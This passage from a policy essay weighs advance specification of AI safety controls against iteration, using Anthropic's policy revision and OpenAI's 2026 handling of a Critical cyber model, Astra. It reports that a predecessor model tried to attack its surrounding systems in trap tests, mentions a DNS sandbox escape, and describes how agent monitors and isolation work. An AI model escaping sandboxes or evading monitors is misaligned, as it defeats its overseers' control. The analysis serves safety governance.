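That discussion followed Holden Karnofsky's defence of the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, led the revision. He points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. He accepts that the company was responsible for giving people the impression that the commitments were firmer than they were.

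Williams and Freund started out critical and became more positive. They worry that a published report admitting high risk will never attract as much attention as a pause would have, and that other companies will weaken their own promises. But they think an honest policy is better than a promise Anthropic wouldn't have kept, and they note that Anthropic has not lowered any existing protection.

This history is weaker evidence against advance specification than it first appears. Anthropic built the ASL-3 safeguards it had described in detail, activated them in May 2025, and credits the policy with pushing it to develop better classifiers. The levels that caused problems were the ones it had left largely unspecified. The comparison is imperfect because ASL-3 was also cheaper and easier, which is partly why Anthropic could describe it in advance. Still, competition and slow government action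 would have put the same pressure on a fully specified pledge.

The ambiguous tests do support the sceptics, but they cast doubt on the trigger for the controls, not on what the controls should be. Anthropic could not tell whether a model was dangerous enough to need them. A more precise list of safeguards would not have settled that question or removed the company's power to cancel its own promise.

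### OpenAI's safeguards at the Critical level

OpenAI's April 2025 framework required safeguards during development, as well as before release, for any model that reached the Critical level, but OpenAI had not specified those safeguards. The framework's appendix gives examples for High models only. In all three tracked areas, OpenAI was to halt further development of Critical models until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It expected to update the framework before it had any such model.

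OpenAI had thus required its safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk and made halting the default, but left the functions, values and evidence to be specified later. This was reasonable in principle, since a company that doesn't want to halt has a reason to write the missing parts in time.

The test came in August 2026.

| Date | What OpenAI wrote | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity; Astra work must meet stricter controls | Paused the Astra work that did not yet meet them |
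| 18 August | More detailed requirements for isolation and monitoring | Reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models for release; kept its largest planned run on hold; let some Astra work continue |
| 28 August | | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Astra is Critical; its safeguards are sufficient for release | Prepared a general release, with the most advanced cyber abilities limited to a small group of testers |

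OpenAI published the first announcement, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the day after deciding that it could not rule out Critical capability. The stricter controls included isolated test environments, restricted network and tool access, better protection of the weights, and monitoring of every use of Astra as an agent.

Whether OpenAI followed its own framework depends on when the instruction to halt applied. On a lenient reading, it applied only once OpenAI found that Astra was Critical, on 1 September. The company had already written new controls by then, so there was nothing left to halt. On a strict reading, OpenAI should have stopped all Astra development on 7 August until a Critical standard existed, but it stopped only part of it. The framework doesn't settle which reading is correct, though it gives the strict one some support by calling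 for extreme caution with models that are merely forecast to reach the level. Developers will also rarely be certain that a model has reached it when caution matters most.

Even on the lenient reading, OpenAI set the standard and judged its own compliance within 25 days. In its post of 1 September, OpenAI wrote that safeguards for a model like Astra must keep malicious users from developing attacks on well-protected critical systems and quickly detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself, and concluded that Astra's safeguards were good enough. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had expected to update its framework first, but the update was still unfinished in mid-August, when most of the document dated from 2023.

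The evidence had a similar weakness. The framework calls for a way to measure each safeguard and a threshold that the safeguard has to reach. According to the September post, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to get forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in 12 still got past the model's own refusals, though other safeguards might have caught those attempts. The post gives no threshold, and without one published beforehand, an outsider can't tell whether 91.5% was high enough.

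OpenAI also set traps based on the hardest ExploitGym tasks to test whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. The post doesn't give the number of tests, so readers can't calculate an upper bound on how often Astra would try. With 100 tests, the 3/n rule would put that bound at 3%.

### How much OpenAI could have written in 2025

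The example controls that OpenAI published for High models in April 2025 are very close to what it required of Astra. If the case against early specification were right, nobody could have written useful controls for Astra at that time.

| Example for High models, April 2025 | Requirement for Astra, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| A monitoring model supervises agents' actions | Monitoring covers all Astra use with tools, including training and tests |
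| Sandboxes and limited internet access | Stronger sandboxes; one break-in must not be enough to reach the internet |
| Limited credentials | Fewer permanent privileges |
| Encryption and strict limits on access to models | Further encryption and protection of the weights |

OpenAI had known the functions for almost 16 months. The biggest change was in coverage. Before the intrusion into Hugging Face, OpenAI mainly monitored frontier training runs and models in use inside the company, and did not monitor every run that used tools. It could have specified in 2025 that monitoring must cover every such run, without knowing anything about Astra.

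A Critical standard written in 2025 would probably not have prevented the intrusion, because OpenAI had not designated either of the models involved as Critical. But it would have let the company prepare for Astra in advance. Instead, OpenAI had to pause work while moving it into safer environments.

The sceptics have a point that the details of controls are hard to specify in advance. OpenAI's new monitoring starts with detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token, and passes suspicious cases to slower, more thorough investigators. Someone writing rules in 2025 would have had trouble choosing that design, and might have blocked it by requiring a different one. Specifying what a control must do also doesn't guarantee that it works. The DNS escape of 20 September came a month after OpenAI described its stronger network isolation.

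### Early release and iteration

In December 2024, Karnofsky proposed a middle course in which companies treat their safety commitments like new software. They should publish an early version, try it, notice what goes wrong, and improve it. He argued that research good enough to support detailed rules could take decades, and that neither AI development nor regulation should wait that long. He asked critics to worry less about a lack of rigour and more about how often companies revise their frameworks, and whether they list their open questions and eventually resolve them.

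Companies have since revised their frameworks often. Anthropic published version 3.0 in February 2026 and three more versions by the end of May. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies with similar frameworks, and regulators in California, New York and the European Union have based legal requirements on them. If complete and well-tested rules had been demanded in 2023, these frameworks and legal requirements might not exist.

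But the frequency of revisions is a poor measure on its own, because a revision that removes a safeguard counts the same as one that adds it. By that measure, dropping the pause pledge was progress. Karnofsky would probably agree that it was, since he expects a completely new kind of framework to change dramatically. People who had relied on the pledge, some of whom reportedly chose jobs because of it, had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more but keep the condition that triggered a pause.

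The comparison with software is also imperfect, because a company that releases a bad product usually hears from customers within days and can restore the old version. A bad limit on a grid agent may go unnoticed for years, since most limits are seriously tested only rarely, and a single failure may then be irreversible. Iteration works much better for controls that can be tested often with drills and deliberate attacks.

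The method would be safer if a developer could tighten a requirement at any time but had to publish its reasons and get an outsider's agreement before loosening one. This rule might have made it harder for Anthropic to lengthen its testing interval from three months to six, which seems to have been a sensible change. That drawback would be fairly small if the outsider could decide within a few weeks.

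### Principles first, rules later

Schuett and colleagues place requirements on a scale from broad principles, such as "AI systems should be safe and secure", to specific rules, such as a duty to follow a particular test protocol. Rules are easier to enforce and make it clearer what a developer must do, but principles are more adaptable when a regulator doesn't yet know which practice works best. Schuett and colleagues recommend that governments start with principles, closely supervise how developers apply them, and quickly build up their own expertise. They expect the requirements to become more specific over time, at different speeds for different subjects.

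This fits the evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI quite well, since both companies could describe the next set of safeguards in some detail but not the set after that. It also allows for some rules going out of date faster than others, because a legislature could require two-person access to model weights now and leave tests for deception to a regulator's judgement.

Supervision is the difficult part, because developers can define "safe and secure" however they want unless someone has the access, expertise and authority to challenge them. Governments have mostly adopted only the first half of the proposal. In California, for example, a developer doesn't need an official to approve its plan before it trains or releases a model.

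It is also unclear who would decide when to write specific rules. Developers can nearly always argue that the science is immature, and they will usually be partly right. For each subject, a law could set a date by which the regulator must either write a specific rule or publish its reasons for not doing so. That date could reasonably have passed already for network isolation, monitoring of agents that use tools, and two-person access to weights.

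### Fixed functions and open values

Another option is to fix the functions and the kinds of evidence now and leave the values open to revision. NIST's catalogue already works partly this way, with blanks that each organisation fills in. An organisation can fill a blank with whatever value is convenient, but a rule can avoid this by fixing how to calculate the value.

For the grid agent's hard stop, the rule could fix a harm limit and derive the deadline from the agent's speed and the size of its actions. With a limit of 100,000 customers, ten commands a second and 5,000 customers per command, the longest allowed time is

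100,000 ÷ (10 × 5,000) = 2 seconds.

An agent that sends one command a minute would take 20 minutes to do the same harm. A fixed 60-second limit would be 30 times too long for the first agent and 20 times shorter than necessary for the second. If the utility bought a faster agent, the same method would still work but would give a shorter time limit. Someone other than the utility would have to set the harm limit, and an assessor would have to check the other numbers.

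Some settings, such as a monitor's sensitivity, are best found through use. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned Astra's safeguards could interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. OpenAI plans to keep adjusting them. Any sensitivity level set by a rule before the release would have been a guess, but a rule could still have required OpenAI to count and report both false alarms and missed attacks.

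This approach doesn't suit features that can't be revised later, such as the thickness of a shielded wall, which a developer has to choose with a generous margin. A list of functions will also be incomplete, so whoever keeps it needs a quick way to add to it. For example, Anthropic's 2026 policy added a category for models that could manipulate how their successors are trained. An emergency stop does little about that danger, because nobody would know to use it.

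The evidence is the hardest part to specify in advance. For a stop mechanism or a sandbox, a rule can require attacks by a strong model, unannounced drills, and a pass mark that the operator publishes before it sees the results. There is no accepted test for a model's intentions, and a rule that named one would probably give false assurance. A rule could still specify what happens until the evidence is good enough, as OpenAI's instruction to halt was meant to do, provided that an outsider decides when that point is reached. The utility could apply the same default on a smaller scale by letting the grid agent recommend plans for switching, but not carry them out, until an assessor accepts the utility's evidence.
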